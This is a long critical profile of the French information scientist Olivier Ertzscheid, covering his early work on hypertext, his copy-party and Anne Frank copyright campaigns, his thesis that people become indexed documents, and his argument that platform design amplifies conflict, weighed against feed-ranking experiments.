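# Olivier Ertzscheid: French information scientist and critic of digital platforms

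## Training, university career and public role

Olivier Ertzscheid (born 1972) is a French researcher in information and communication sciences, a discipline that studies documents, media, and how people find and share information. He is a *maître de conférences* at the University of Nantes, a permanent teaching and research post ranking below professor. English-language newspapers generally call him a lecturer. Most people outside the university know him through affordance.info, his blog on the politics of digital technology. His work centres on the ideas that search engines and social networks treat people as documents, that the design of online platforms steers their users, and that machines now write a growing part of the web.

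English-speaking universities have no exact equivalent of his discipline. It combines the questions of librarians and media scholars, so a researcher can move from studying library catalogues to studying Facebook without changing department. Indexing, which means describing and recording items so that a catalogue or search engine can find them, connects the two fields.

The French defence ministry's libraries, for example, keep a record for Ertzscheid's *Les IA à l'assaut du cyberespace* (2024), his book on machine-made text. A cataloguer has entered the author's name, his year of birth to distinguish him from any namesake, the publisher, the length (139 pages) and the class number 006.3. That number means artificial intelligence in the Dewey Decimal Classification, so a reader who has never heard of Ertzscheid can find the book by subject. A search engine does a similar job without a cataloguer.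 It fetches a web page, splits the text into words, and adds the page's address to a list for each word. When somebody types "Anne Frank copyright", the engine finds the pages that appear on all three lists and ranks them, partly by how many other pages link to each. It relies on calculations from words and links, whereas the cataloguer judged what the book was about. Much of Ertzscheid's later work, beginning with a 2009 article on human beings as documents, concerns what happens when people are processed in these ways.

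### From literature to Nantes

He came to the field from literary studies. He signed *Pratiques énonciatives hypertextuelles* (2004), an article for the online monthly *Archée*, as a doctor of letters of the University of Toulouse-Le Mirail. The article probably comes from his doctoral thesis, since one footnote refers to "chapter three, point 3.3" and the article has no chapters.

Its subject is hypertext, writing that readers move through by following links. Some critics had made large claims for it in the 1990s. According to a reading of the American scholar George Landow that Ertzscheid quotes, Landow thought that links gave the reader complete control of the text. Other writers coined words such as "wreader" for the resulting hybrid of writer and reader. Ertzscheid thought most of these claims were overblown.

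Ertzscheid held that hypertext had changed little about authorship, beyond sharpening the division between the person responsible for a work's content and the person who engineers its form. His example of such engineering is Eduardo Kac, a poet who worked in holograms and described his writing as eight technical stages, from modelling the letters to a final synthesis in white light. Drawing on Roland Barthes, Ertzscheid recalled that medieval scholars already distinguished the *scriptor*, who copied a text, from the *compilator*, who added to it, the *commentator*, who explained it, and the *auctor*, who put forward his own ideas while relying on earlier authorities. In his view, multimedia tools extended the reach of these functions and let them separate, but did not change their nature.

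Ertzscheid accepted that hypertext creates real cooperation between reader and author, but only when the author allows it, and mostly over how the material is arranged. The author largely keeps control over what the text means. He noticed that people who called the reader a co-author tended to soon qualify the claim. The philosopher Régis Debray, for example, called the reader a co-author and then, a few words later, a writer "in second". Ertzscheid preferred the novelist Michael Joyce's phrase "reader-as-author" because it implies taking turns, since whoever starts to write has, for that moment, stopped reading. He added that there is nothing new in claiming that one person does both at once, because every author has always been the first reader of the work.

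The argument works well for the literary hypertexts he had in mind, where one writer creates the links and readers choose among them. It works less well for wikis, where any reader can rewrite a sentence and change its meaning without asking the writer. Wikipedia was already three years old when the article came out.

The second half of the article is about memory. Ertzscheid argued that people with so many tools for storing what they read hand over to machines the work of memory that reading used to demand, so that "recording" overtakes "remembering" (he used the English words). He distinguished two kinds of memory. Causal memory, which normally belongs to organisations, keeps everything until somebody deliberately deletes it, as with a browser's history. In associative memory, which normally belongs to individuals, items are lost without a deliberate decision, through accumulation, trauma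 or unconscious choice. He proposed that hypertext reverses this arrangement. Individuals acquire causal memory, while associative memory moves to the collective, which links everyone's recordings together in ways that no member controls.

He offered no observations of readers, and his "planetary hypercortex" is a metaphor. Still, one half of the exchange is easy to recognise in a browser's history, which keeps every page visited until the user clears it. He also saw why the exchange mattered, because people build their identities through memory and recollection, and changing who does the remembering changes how those identities form. He started from a similar worry in his later writing on the traces that people leave online.

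A companion piece, *De la note de bas de page au lien hypertexte* (2004), traces the hyperlink back to the footnote. He deposited both texts in a French open archive on 14 June 2004. By spring 2012 he held his post at Nantes, and he carried out the first of his two best-known public actions at La Roche-sur-Yon, a town in the Vendée where the university has a library and a technical institute (IUT).

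### The blog and the case against journals

*Olivier Ertzscheid*, his author page on the large French journal platform Cairn.info, lists sixteen articles and three books. It describes him as someone who follows the web "in real time" on his blog and regularly answers the press. The newest article listed there dates from 2012, but the blog has more than 3,000 posts, according to *Affordance.info*, an entry in a reading guide from the Dutch technology institute Waag.

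Waag's guide recommends him for jargon-free criticism of platforms and language models, and especially of Parcoursup, the state system through which French school-leavers apply to higher education. According to the guide, he usually publishes the most accessible critical analysis within days when Parcoursup is in the news, and his blog shows that algorithms in schools, benefits offices and courts carry political choices that officials present as technically neutral. Writers on academic blogging in France have grouped him with the sociologist Baptiste Coulmont, the linguist Jean Véronis and the historian André Gunthert.

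His readers include people who teach the subject in schools. In French Guiana, school librarians on temporary contracts compiled the Académie de Guyane's *Répertoire de synthèse sur les grands auteurs de l'info-com* (2016), a directory of the field's main thinkers. It begins with Melvil Dewey, Paul Otlet and Suzanne Briet as founders of documentation, and puts Ertzscheid first in its list of contemporaries, ahead of the American researcher danah boyd. Although the directory is a working aid and does not represent the discipline's judgment, it suggests that his writing reaches people a specialist journal might not.

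In *Pourquoi je ne publie(rai) plus (jamais) dans des revues scientifiques*, a blog post that appeared in the academic journal *Tracés*, Ertzscheid (2018) explained why he no longer wished to publish in academic journals and did not expect to again. He cited the failings of peer review (in which other specialists judge an article before a journal accepts it), how few people read the results, and the cost to the public.

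The complaint about readership is hard to answer for a writer like Ertzscheid. An analysis of Parcoursup is useful in the week when families are arguing about it, and few journals could review and publish one that quickly. The complaint about cost also has force, since public money often pays for both the researcher's salary and the library's subscription. But neither complaint addresses the purpose of peer review.

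A speaker at the Académie des sciences put the opposing case fairly, granting that discovery matters more than publication but arguing that publication exposes researchers to their colleagues' criticism and so shows them where their work is weak. The speaker cited the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman, who left his great results in an open archive, never sent them to a journal, and won the Fields Medal in 2006 but refused it. Perelman's example supports the blogger less than it seems to, because other mathematicians spent years going through his proofs line by line, which amounted to severe peer review without a journal. A blog post may attract sharp comments or none, and nobody is obliged to look for its mistakes.

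La Vie des idées (2026) describes an industry of fraud in scientific publishing. Predatory journals imitate serious ones and print almost anything for a modest fee, while "paper mills" sell researchers a co-author credit or a whole article written by AI. The trade accounts for hundreds of thousands of publications. This supports Ertzscheid if his point is that calling a publication a journal guarantees little about its quality. It doesn't support giving up peer review, because predatory journals are worthless precisely because they don't do it. His reasons for writing a blog therefore seem good, but they seem weaker as reasons for writing only a blog, at least where he makes factual claims that a referee could have checked.

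### The copy party

His two campaigns on copyright also reflect the dislike of paying twice for knowledge. The first began with an amendment that digital rights campaigners had opposed. French law has long allowed people to copy a work for their own use without the rights holder's permission. In late 2011, while the French parliament was debating a bill on the levy that compensates rights holders for these private copies, the deputy Lionel Tardy had a committee add the condition that the copy must come from a lawful source. La Quadrature du Net's *Le Sénat doit rétablir l'exception pour copie privée* (2011) objected that the bill was supposed to deal only with the levy and that the amendment reduced the public's rights. The law passed on 20 December with the condition in it.

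Lionel Maurel, a librarian at the national library who writes on copyright, read the new wording differently. He argued that because a public library is a lawful source and the text did not require the person copying to own the work, library users could copy books and discs on the premises, even works still in copyright, if they brought their own equipment and kept the copies for themselves. They could not use the library's photocopiers and scanners for this, because other rules govern those machines.

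Another librarian, Silvère Mercier, took up this reading. The Local (2012) reported in January that he was urging libraries to hold "copy parties", where members would bring laptops and cameras and copy whatever they liked. He asked why this should shock anyone when a library's first purpose is to distribute books and works of art. The idea existed only on a blog until Ertzscheid proposed holding a copy party. He got the town of La Roche-sur-Yon to agree and set up a website for the event, which the organisers jokingly billed as a world exclusive. The university library there hosted it on 7 March 2012.

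Several dozen people came, some from Belgium. The national radio stations France Info and France Inter interviewed the organisers, and journalists generally understood that nobody was pirating anything. Librarians were harder to persuade, which surprised the organisers, and some feared that the stunt would backfire. Their fear was understandable, because Maurel's reading, though careful, relied on a gap in the statute that legislators could close if they noticed it. A critic might add that lawmakers who tolerate private copying are thinking of a person alone at home, and that a publicised gathering stretches the meaning of "private" even if each copy made there meets the conditions.

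Later that year, Maurel, Mercier and Ertzscheid defended the event in *A "Copy Party" in the Library*, a fifteen-page article for the journal *Médium*. In 2014, the French librarians' magazine *Bibliothèque(s)* included an article explaining what a copy party was in *Bibliothèques et communs de la connaissance*, its issue on knowledge as a shared resource.

### Anne Frank's diary

The second campaign brought a threat of legal action. In France, as in the rest of the European Union, copyright normally ends on the 1 January after the seventieth anniversary of the author's death. Anne Frank died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in 1945, so copyright in her diary would have ended on 1 January 2016. The Anne Frank Fund in Basel, founded by her father Otto, holds the rights and disputed this date.

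In October 2015, before the date arrived, Ertzscheid put two French versions of the diary on his site and called for civil disobedience. Maurel relayed the call and joined in, according to patrick_g (2015) in *Le journal d'Anne Franck et le copyright*, published on a French free-software site. Ertzscheid soon took the files down, after the paperback publisher Livre de Poche sent him a formal notice that the translators' copyright was still running. The publisher was right on this point, because a translation has its own term of protection. The end of Anne Frank's copyright could free only what she had written, in Dutch.

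He then announced that he would post the Dutch text on New Year's Day. Isabelle Attard, a member of the French parliament, had separately made the same plan, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *Anne Frank's diary to be published online in challenge to copyright* (2015). In late December the Fund wrote to him. According to the Guardian's report, quoted in Currier (2016), it demanded that he desist, announce at once that he had been "misinformed" about the copyright, and pay damages, plus €1,000 for each day he failed to comply.

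The Fund made two arguments, which cover different texts. The first, summarised by the French librarians' association in ABF's *L'entrée dans le domaine public du journal d'Anne Frank* (2016), was that Otto Frank became a co-author by cutting passages he found too personal before the diary first appeared in 1947. The seventy-year copyright term would then run from his death in 1980. The second, set out in The Local's *Anne Frank diary to go online amid legal row* (2015), relied on Dutch law, which protects a work for fifty years from publication if it was first published after its author's death and before 1995. A Dutch state institute published a further version in 1986, so that version would stay in copyright until 2037.

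The second argument doesn't help with the 1947 text, because fifty years from 1947 ended in 1997. The claim to that text therefore depends on Otto Frank's co-authorship, which many people found far-fetched. patrick_g asked how censoring a text creates a new work. *Des lunettes pour les ayants droit d'Anne Frank*, an opinion piece in the University of Namur's repository, accused the rights holders of short sight and double vision, the latter presumably because they saw two authors where there was one. In the Fund's favour, an editor who selects and arranges material with originality may earn a right in the arrangement, but that is much less than a share in the authorship of Anne Frank's sentences. For passages first printed in 1986, Otto Frank's cuts are irrelevant, but the Dutch rule is a serious obstacle, at least in the Netherlands. The Fund could also cite a Dutch court, which by the Fund's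 account had confirmed on 23 December that the book was still in copyright.

On 30 December, Ertzscheid described himself to the news agency AFP as an activist for the public domain. He called the resistance to publication "appalling", pointing out that Hitler's *Mein Kampf* would enter the public domain that same Friday. On 1 January he posted the diary's Dutch text on his blog. He now insisted that he was within the law, though in October he had called for disobedience. He called the diary a "gift" and wrote, "It belongs to everyone." Attard published the text on her own site the same day.

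Others followed, including the network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer, who congratulated them both, offered the Dutch text in two formats of his own, and urged as many people as possible to do the same. Ertzscheid answered the Fund's lawyers in an open letter. TeleRead reported that the librarians' association asked for copyright terms to be the same across Europe and for a positive definition of the public domain, which the law has tended to treat as whatever remains after protection expires.

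The Fund was considering legal action, according to a Swissinfo report quoted in beSpacific's *Diary of Anne Frank published on both a blog and a website*. The dispute was difficult for both sides because they argued from different laws, and a page posted in France can also be opened in the Netherlands. Ertzscheid and Attard relied on the European seventy-year rule as France applies it, while the Fund relied on an older Dutch provision.

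## People as documents: search engines and digital identity

In 2009, Ertzscheid published *L'homme est un document comme les autres* ("Man is a document like any other") in the journal *Hermès*. The article, which Cairn.info lists as his most viewed, argued that search engines and social networks had begun to index people as librarians index books, and that the companies behind them made money from it. He reached this conclusion by briefly tracing how indexing expanded to new kinds of material and, last, to people.

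### How people entered the index

Until the late 1990s, search engines indexed little besides public web pages. They could not reach private email, files on people's computers, or the "deep" web, the pages that a site builds only when somebody fills in a form, such as a list of trains from Nantes to Paris on a given morning. Ertzscheid called these masses of documents continents, and he thought they had since drifted together. Google helped by announcing in April 2008 that it would index some of the data behind web forms, but mostly people brought the documents within reach themselves, by adopting webmail and installing programs that index a hard disk.

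He had already described this merger in *Le Monde* in April 2005, in a piece whose title referred to the day when our hard disk would have disappeared. He returned to it with Gabriel Gallezot, a colleague from Nice, in *Etude exploratoire des pratiques d'indexation sociale comme une renégociation des espaces documentaires* (2006). They thought the important question was now who was doing the indexing, and no longer what an engine could index. They saw a benefit in having one tool for everything and a risk in having one company behind it, and declined to say whether the change was good or bad overall.

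The continents merged only in the company's view, which took in both private mail and the public web, so the image can mislead. Gmail users can search their own messages, but strangers cannot. The company's view is enough for Ertzscheid's argument, since he worried about how much a single firm could cross-reference.

Advertising then turned indexing into a business. Ertzscheid wrote that indexing had stayed clear of commerce for centuries, a slight exaggeration, since telephone directories sold tradesmen bigger entries long before Google existed. Sponsored links went further by letting advertisers buy a word and have their advertisement appear on any page containing suitable words. Ertzscheid later wrote about this trade as "linguistic capitalism". It gave search companies a reason to index text that nobody would ever search for. His clearest example is Gmail, which Google launched on 1 April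 2004. Its software scanned private messages as if they were web pages and matched advertisements to their keywords. Google stopped using the content of emails for advertising in 2017.

Users meanwhile took on some of the indexing. Web authors had once been able to put keywords in a page's code, but few knew how, and marketing firms added so many false keywords, including their competitors', that search engines came to largely ignore them. Tagging was easier, because anybody on the bookmark-sharing site Del.icio.us or the photo site Flickr could attach any word to an item. Together, the tags formed a rough classification, or "folksonomy". In 2006 Ertzscheid and Gallezot thought this might offer an alternative to the big engines' monopoly. By 2009 Ertzscheid was less hopeful. Yahoo had bought Del.icio.us, and tagging had got people into the habit of indexing whatever they came across.

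The last step came with social networks, which he discussed again in a 2020 book. A Facebook profile of the time looked much like a library's record of a book, with a name, a date of birth, headings (politics, religion, sexual orientation) and links to related items, in this case friends. The site notified those friends of every change, however small. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted to map the relationships of everyone in the world. Ertzscheid called the result a "pan-catalogue" of human individuals and pointed out that search engines could index the profiles too.

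### Briet's antelope

He explained what it means for a person to become a document by drawing on Suzanne Briet, the French librarian whose 1951 manifesto appeared in English as *What is Documentation?* (2006). Briet held that a star, a pebble in a torrent and a living animal are not documents, but that a photograph of the star, a stone in a museum of mineralogy and an animal catalogued and shown in a zoo are. Her best-known example, part of which *Curating information* reproduces, is an antelope of a new kind that an explorer captures in Africa and brings home. For Briet, the antelope becomes a document once scholars examine and classify it, because it then serves as evidence.

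Ertzscheid quoted a tidier version, in which the antelope "becomes physical evidence" after its capture. The wording is probably not Briet's own, since it reads much more like information scholar Michael Buckland's paraphrase in *The Expansion of Bibliography* (2018). Buckland also remarks that Briet did little to justify her claims.

In Ertzscheid's version, ordinary life is the plain and the social network is the zoo. Someone who joins a network states who they are, adds pictures and connections, and so becomes available for other people's purposes. He concluded that such a person no longer owns their identity, has little control over who sees it, and underestimates its commercial purpose.

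Briet's example of a star suggests a more exact comparison than her antelope. In that example, the documents are photographs and catalogue entries, not the star itself. Facebook likewise holds only records about its members. Ertzscheid's title therefore goes further than his argument, which shows that a person's *identity* online consists of documents. That is still a serious matter if an employer or an advertiser sees only the records.

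### What happens to a photograph

Ertzscheid defined digital identity as the collection of traces we leave, knowingly or not, as we browse, buy and talk online. These include what we write and film, our login details and our purchases. Once search engines or social networks have "remixed" them, the traces define our digital reputation.

Suppose Claire photographs a colleague's retirement dinner and posts the picture on her profile with a caption. Ertzscheid called this ego-documentation. He accepted that she is in control at this point, but warned that she will find it much harder to control where the picture goes next. Her friends then tag the guests and add comments. This is inter-documentation, in which members of a group describe one another. Paul, one of the guests, has no account and never wanted one, but anyone who can see the picture can now connect his name with his face.

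Alter-documentation begins when the picture leaves the circle Claire meant it for. The network's software might detect that the people who commented all like the same wine, and show them a merchant's advertisement. A recruiter who searches for a guest by name might find the picture of him holding a glass. Ertzscheid thought the company gained because each new use adds detail the company can sell. He allowed that members also gain, because they come across things they would not have looked for.

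At each stage somebody describes or rearranges the picture again for a new use. French information scientists call this redocumentarisation. Ertzscheid took the term from Manuel Zacklad, who had in mind a reader rearranging material to suit their own interpretation. This is ordinary and often helpful, as when a student annotates a library book. The trouble in Claire's case is that the "reader" may be an advertising system, whose interpretation she never sees.

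Paul's case shows a gap in the definition. If digital identity consists of the traces *we* leave, Paul has hardly any digital identity, because other people left all the traces about him.

Ertzscheid divided the web's development into three ages. The World Wide Web gave documents addresses, and the World Live Web indexed new material as it appeared. In the World Life Web, which he believed was just beginning, people's identities are indexed, and the process will be complete when no boundary separates what we do online from what we do offline. His evidence for this last step was thin. He cited Google Gears, a service that let people use Gmail and other Google programs without a connection, but using those programs offline does not index a person's offline life. Phones that record their owners' movements would have been better evidence.

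### The handbook and the profiles

In 2013 Ertzscheid put these ideas into *Qu'est-ce que l'identité numérique ?*, a short free handbook. It grew out of a training day that five students had prepared, according to Benjamin Caraco's review, *Olivier Ertzscheid, Qu'est-ce que l'identité numérique* (2014). An English edition, *What is Digital Identity*, followed in 2016.

The book's chapter *Identity logics* starts in March 1974 with SAFARI, a French government plan to connect the files of different public services through a single number for each person. The plan's rejection led to the data protection law of 6 January 1978. This history makes the 2009 article seem less novel, because states were keeping files on people long before Facebook. Julien Pierre (2011), in *Internet et les données à caractère personnel*, goes back further, to the first police record cards, and notes that the early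 automatic systems for classifying populations were later used in genocides. Facebook differed in that people supplied much of the information themselves, to a company, and usually with pleasure.

The handbook also redefines digital identity to cover both the traces and their reflection in search engines, and reputation to mean what others say about a person. So Paul at the dinner acquires a reputation without having done anything online, which seems right. The book sorts a person's own traces into profile traces (who they are), browsing traces (how they behave) and written traces (what they think). It compares our imagined identity to a hermit crab, safe in its shell, and our actual identity to *Caulerpa taxifolia*, an invasive seaweed that spreads beyond anyone's control.

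The book's advice is modest by comparison. Ertzscheid advises readers to reserve their own name, take part online, decide how much to keep private and monitor what appears about them. Caraco notes that Ertzscheid rules out complete control from the start. Caraco found the book useful but would have liked a fuller classification of social networks, with examples.

The semiotician Fanny Georges divided digital identity differently in *Who are you doing* (2009). She distinguished declared identity, which users enter themselves, from acting identity, which the system reports about their actions, and calculated identity, which the system calculates as numbers. For example, "Fanny Georges is now friend with Laurent Poulain" is part of acting identity, while the total of 180 friends is part of calculated identity.

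The two schemes overlap less than they seem to. Ertzscheid's profile traces match her declared identity fairly well, but his browsing traces differ from her acting identity because they are mostly visible only to the company, while the site displays acting identity to other members. His list also has no category for the friend count, which no user enters and which exists only because an engineer decided that the site should calculate it.

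Georges also examined 61 Facebook profiles from a distance, after finding that people she interviewed rebuilt their memories to suit her questions. She compared "hyper-visible" users, who had completed every field, with "hidden" ones, who had completed none. The hidden users had usually left little more than a name and a picture, but Facebook's reports of their activity and its running totals were enough to tell them apart. Georges (2008) reported in an earlier account of the work, *L'identité dans le web 2.0, une hypostase de l'immédiateté*, that the hidden users were less active than the others but just as well connected locally.

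The sample is small, and choosing the two extremes leaves out most users. Still, the study corrects Ertzscheid's claim that people joining Facebook had to state their political, sexual and religious preferences, since the hidden users evidently had not. It also supports his thesis better than the profile form he relied on, because leaving those fields blank did not keep the hidden users out of the catalogue.

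### Is a trace a document?

Louise Merzeau, who worked in the same discipline at Nanterre, doubted that "document" was the right word. A document, like a sign or a message, is at least partly intentional. Most digital traces are produced by a machine's calculations or connections, often without the person noticing. In *De la surveillance à la veille*, Merzeau (2009) therefore held that theories built on signs, messages and documents could not assess what was at stake. She argued similarly in *Du signe à la trace* (2009), describing traces as useful and meaningful "without yet being documents". That article appeared a few pages before Ertzscheid's in the same issue of *Hermès*.

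This objection would be strong if Ertzscheid meant a document in the everyday sense, but he took his idea from Briet. In her example, an antelope running across a plain doesn't mean anything by it, and becomes a document because of what people later do with it. Merzeau similarly says that the meaning of traces depends on whoever extracts, annotates and rearranges them. She even adopts the term redocumentarisation, and observes that it partly overlaps with profiling. Here she and Ertzscheid disagree more about terminology than about what happens.

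The comparison with Briet's antelope obscures a difference that Merzeau identifies. Collectors usually want an animal as an example of its kind, so any healthy antelope of the right species would have done. Melissa Adler sets Briet's example beside an 1805 letter in which the owner of an American museum told Thomas Jefferson that he wanted native animals above all, though foreign ones would help "for a comparative view". Merzeau argues that digital tracking reverses the collectors' priority, because the valuable part is now what distinguishes one person from others. She may overstate the change, since Ertzscheid's handbook describes companies selling advertisers data from finely divided samples, and a sample is a group. Still, a profile of one person is no use to someone who wants to know about another.

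A simpler difficulty is that Claire, unlike an antelope, fills in her own label and can lie on it. Ertzscheid noticed that Facebook checked nothing and that a profile might be pure fantasy. Pierre separates information that people enter about themselves from information that others enter about them, and notes that the first kind can be theatrical enough to mislead the marketers who rely on it. In a later article he also objects that definitions like Ertzscheid's neglect what people make of these sites. In *De l'identité numérique à l'individu transmédiatique*, Pierre (2014) follows Merzeau in preferring the term digital "presence", because users decorate their pages, try to make them welcoming and spread themselves over several services.

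The article contains a fair reply, which is that people lose control after they post. Claire wrote the caption, but she has no say in how the recruiter interprets the picture. Decorating a page doesn't help her either, because, as Merzeau observes, the more ways we find to be present online, the more clues we leave. Some people are present online without having written anything. The handbook cites a 2010 study by the security company AVG, which found that 81% of children under two already had a digital presence, usually because their parents had posted photographs. The comparison with a captured animal suits those children and Paul much better than it suits Claire.

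Ertzscheid's argument is weaker on what users understand. He asserted that they underestimated the commercial purpose of their profiles, but he cited no survey. Merzeau described people who dread being tracked but keep posting, which suggests that at least some of them knew what they were giving away. Explaining the business to such people would do little, and changing the site design that keeps them posting would matter more.

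## How platform design steers its users

Ertzscheid examined platform design in two books for C&F éditions. In *L'appétit des géants* ("The giants' appetite"), Ertzscheid (2017) argued that people had themselves created the giants by moving most of their online activity to a handful of platforms. He used "platform" to mean a privately run service that hosts other people's exchanges and sets their rules and ranking. Its algorithms use people's conversations and friendships to sort and eventually decide what they see. He asked what loyalty anyone could expect from such algorithms when advertisers and political campaigns pay for the influence. The book has a preface by the sociologist Antonio Casilli and appeared in "Blogollection", a series that turns blogs into books.

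In his 112-page book *Le monde selon Zuckerberg* ("The world according to Zuckerberg"), Ertzscheid (2020) asks how the web, at thirty, and Facebook, at fifteen, could have turned into a nightmare. He answers in nineteen short texts: seven "portraits" and twelve "préjudices" (harms).

In *Le monde selon Zuckerberg. Portraits et préjudices*, a review for *Management international*, Gilles Rouet (2021) praised the shorter book as a precise, jargon-free synthesis. He noticed that many of its themes came from the blog, but thought Ertzscheid had reworked them into something different from a collection of posts. He was less sure why the book presents the harms in the order it does.

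The portraits include Mark Zuckerberg, Google's founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page, and the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee. Ertzscheid describes platform owners who answer every problem with more technology and, like Peter Pan, refuse to grow up and accept regulation. He also covers insiders who became critics, such as Tristan Harris, formerly of Google. He calls them penitents and says their existence proves that there is an "attentional mafia". Rouet found that phrase unexplained and certainly excessive, and thought it belonged on the blog. He is right, at least if "mafia" implies a conspiracy, because Ertzscheid's main argument requires only that companies sell advertising and compete for people's time.

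Rouet defends the focus on individuals because these men made choices that mattered. But if Facebook's business model explains its conduct, a different chief executive would face the same temptations. Zuckerberg is a special case because he controls a majority of shareholder votes and could accept lower profits.

### Affordance

The blog takes its name from the psychological term "affordance", an action that the design of an object or interface makes possible or invites. In *The Affordance Loop*, Kissane traces the idea to the psychologists James and Eleanor Gibson. James Gibson defined the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, "either for good or ill". An affordance depends on both the object and whoever encounters it. For example, a flat surface at an adult's knee height affords the adult sitting but may be too high for a toddler.

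Designers adopted the word "affordance" after Donald Norman, a psychologist who studied everyday objects, used it in a 1988 book. Norman focused on what people *perceive* they can do. A flat plate on a door suggests pushing and a handle suggests pulling, so a handle on a door that must be pushed misleads people. Designers can deliberately arrange affordances in Norman's sense, which made the idea useful to critics of the web.

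Ertzscheid separates natural affordances from constructed ones and applies the concept to whole services. He compares Facebook to an extremely dense city whose layout keeps ordinary social life slightly unnatural. His thesis, which is also the title of his first "préjudice", is that function creates the organ and technical architecture creates uses. Rouet found the approach solid and fruitful but wanted to know more about affordance, since Ertzscheid had named his blog after it. Rouet suggested explaining it through the difference between what is useful, what is usable and what people use.

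That explanation would have helped, because the title claims more than the concept supports. A chair affords sitting without making anyone sit. *Selective Permeability, Social Media and Epistemic Fragmentation*, an article that applies Gibson's theory to social media, warns that research on information technology often uses "affordance" without the meaning he gave it. It also stresses that people with different capacities encounter objectively different surroundings in the same place. For example, the same button may let a mayor reach thousands of residents and a newcomer reach twelve friends.

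Twitter's retweet button illustrates how platform design steers users. Until late 2009, users who wanted to pass on a message had to copy it, paste it into a new one, type "RT" and the author's name, and often trim the result to 140 characters. Twitter then built a button that did all this at once. The button removed the half-minute in which users might have reconsidered, and gave the company a clear record of who had shared what, which it could later use for ranking. Chris Wetherell, who led the team behind it, told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that his team might have handed a loaded weapon to a four-year-old.

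Users invented retweeting before any engineer built a button for it, so the architecture did not create this use. The first half of Ertzscheid's title fits better, because the function, retweeting, came before the organ, the button. But the button then made retweeting almost effortless, when it had taken a little work before, and this changed how often people did it and probably what they passed on. That is enough to support his criticism of platforms, which requires only that design makes some behaviour much more common.

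### From interaction to conflict

Ertzscheid's argument about Facebook goes as follows:

1. Facebook's revenue depends on interaction, because people who react and reply come back more often and see more advertisements.
2. Its algorithms therefore favour whatever provokes interaction.
3. Conflict provokes a great deal of interaction.
4. So Facebook amplifies conflict, whatever its managers would prefer.

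Ertzscheid concluded that platform design steers users towards clash, division, provocation and polarisation. Mark Zuckerberg illustrates the point about managers, since he had considered working with Hillary Clinton, yet in Ertzscheid's view Facebook helped Donald Trump win. Rouet thought that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, confirmed the analysis when she testified to French deputies in November 2021.

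Internal documents that Haugen copied support the premise about ranking. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that Facebook had adopted a points system in 2018 that gave one point for a like, five for a reshare without text, and thirty for a substantial comment. A post that started an argument in the comments could therefore easily outscore one that drew many likes.

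Research on sharing also supports the claim that conflict provokes interaction. Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden examined 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021). Each additional word about the opposing political side raised the odds of a share by about 67%.

Ertzscheid told AFP that indignation and anger were the sentiments that spread best on Facebook, in The Local's *How Facebook fuelled France's yellow rebellion* (2018). In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), a study of nearly 7,000 *New York Times* articles, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman found that readers were more likely to email articles that made them angry, but also articles that filled them with awe, and that they preferred positive articles overall. Both could be true if people are kinder when they choose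 something for a friend than when they post for a crowd, which would support Ertzscheid's view that a platform's architecture steers its users.

### The feed experiments

The claim that ranking amplifies conflict is harder to test, because researchers need to know what the same person would have seen without ranking. In February 2023, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the posts at the top of each person's ranked feed, along with those that would have come first in chronological order. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports that 62% of the political posts the algorithm chose expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, against 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

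This is good evidence for amplification, but the effect was moderate. More than half of the political posts were angry before any algorithm ranked them, because of who wrote them and whom the users had chosen to follow.

The largest experiments on whether ranked feeds change people found little effect. Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, on *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). For three months around the 2020 American election, they gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed and left the others with the ranked one. The study included 23,391 participants on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram. The chronological group spent much less time on the platforms, as Ertzscheid would expect. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, but more political posts and more from untrustworthy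 sources. At the end, they were no more or less polarised than the others and held similar opinions.

In a companion study of similar size, the team removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. These people saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their polarisation did not measurably change. This counts against the view that the share button causes political hatred.

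A smaller experiment did find an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, for ten days during the 2024 American campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed contempt for opponents or for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made participants rate the other party about two points warmer on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and seeing more made them rate it about two points colder.

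The results conflict less than they seem. Guess and colleagues replaced the whole ranking, which removed some uncivil content but added political posts, while Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile material. The two-point shift is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days. The result suggests that a feed's content matters more than whether it is ordered by an algorithm or chronologically.

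For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching feeds did not change hostility between the parties in either direction. People who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several issues, but people who switched away from it did not change back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns the algorithm off, as the Facebook experiment did, may therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

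All these experiments also leave out the people who write the posts. Hagey and Horwitz reported that a Polish party told Facebook the 2018 change had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. If parties and newspapers adapt in this way, everybody's feed becomes angrier, including the comparison group's, so no experiment on individual users will detect the effect. Ertzscheid's argument is most plausible for this kind of change in what gets posted, though it is also hardest to prove there.

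The suggestion that Facebook *needs* conflict is less well supported. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that Facebook had once counted an angry-face reaction as five likes, but cut its value to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material and were as active as before, so although Facebook needs interaction, it could evidently do without at least some of the anger.

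### The yellow vests

Ertzscheid told AFP that Facebook's technical architecture was "perfectly adapted" to spreading information that carried anger. He was speaking about the *gilets jaunes*, or yellow vests, who began blocking French roads in November 2018 over fuel taxes. Another commentator in the same report blamed that year's change to Facebook's ranking, which favoured posts from groups, individuals and local sources.

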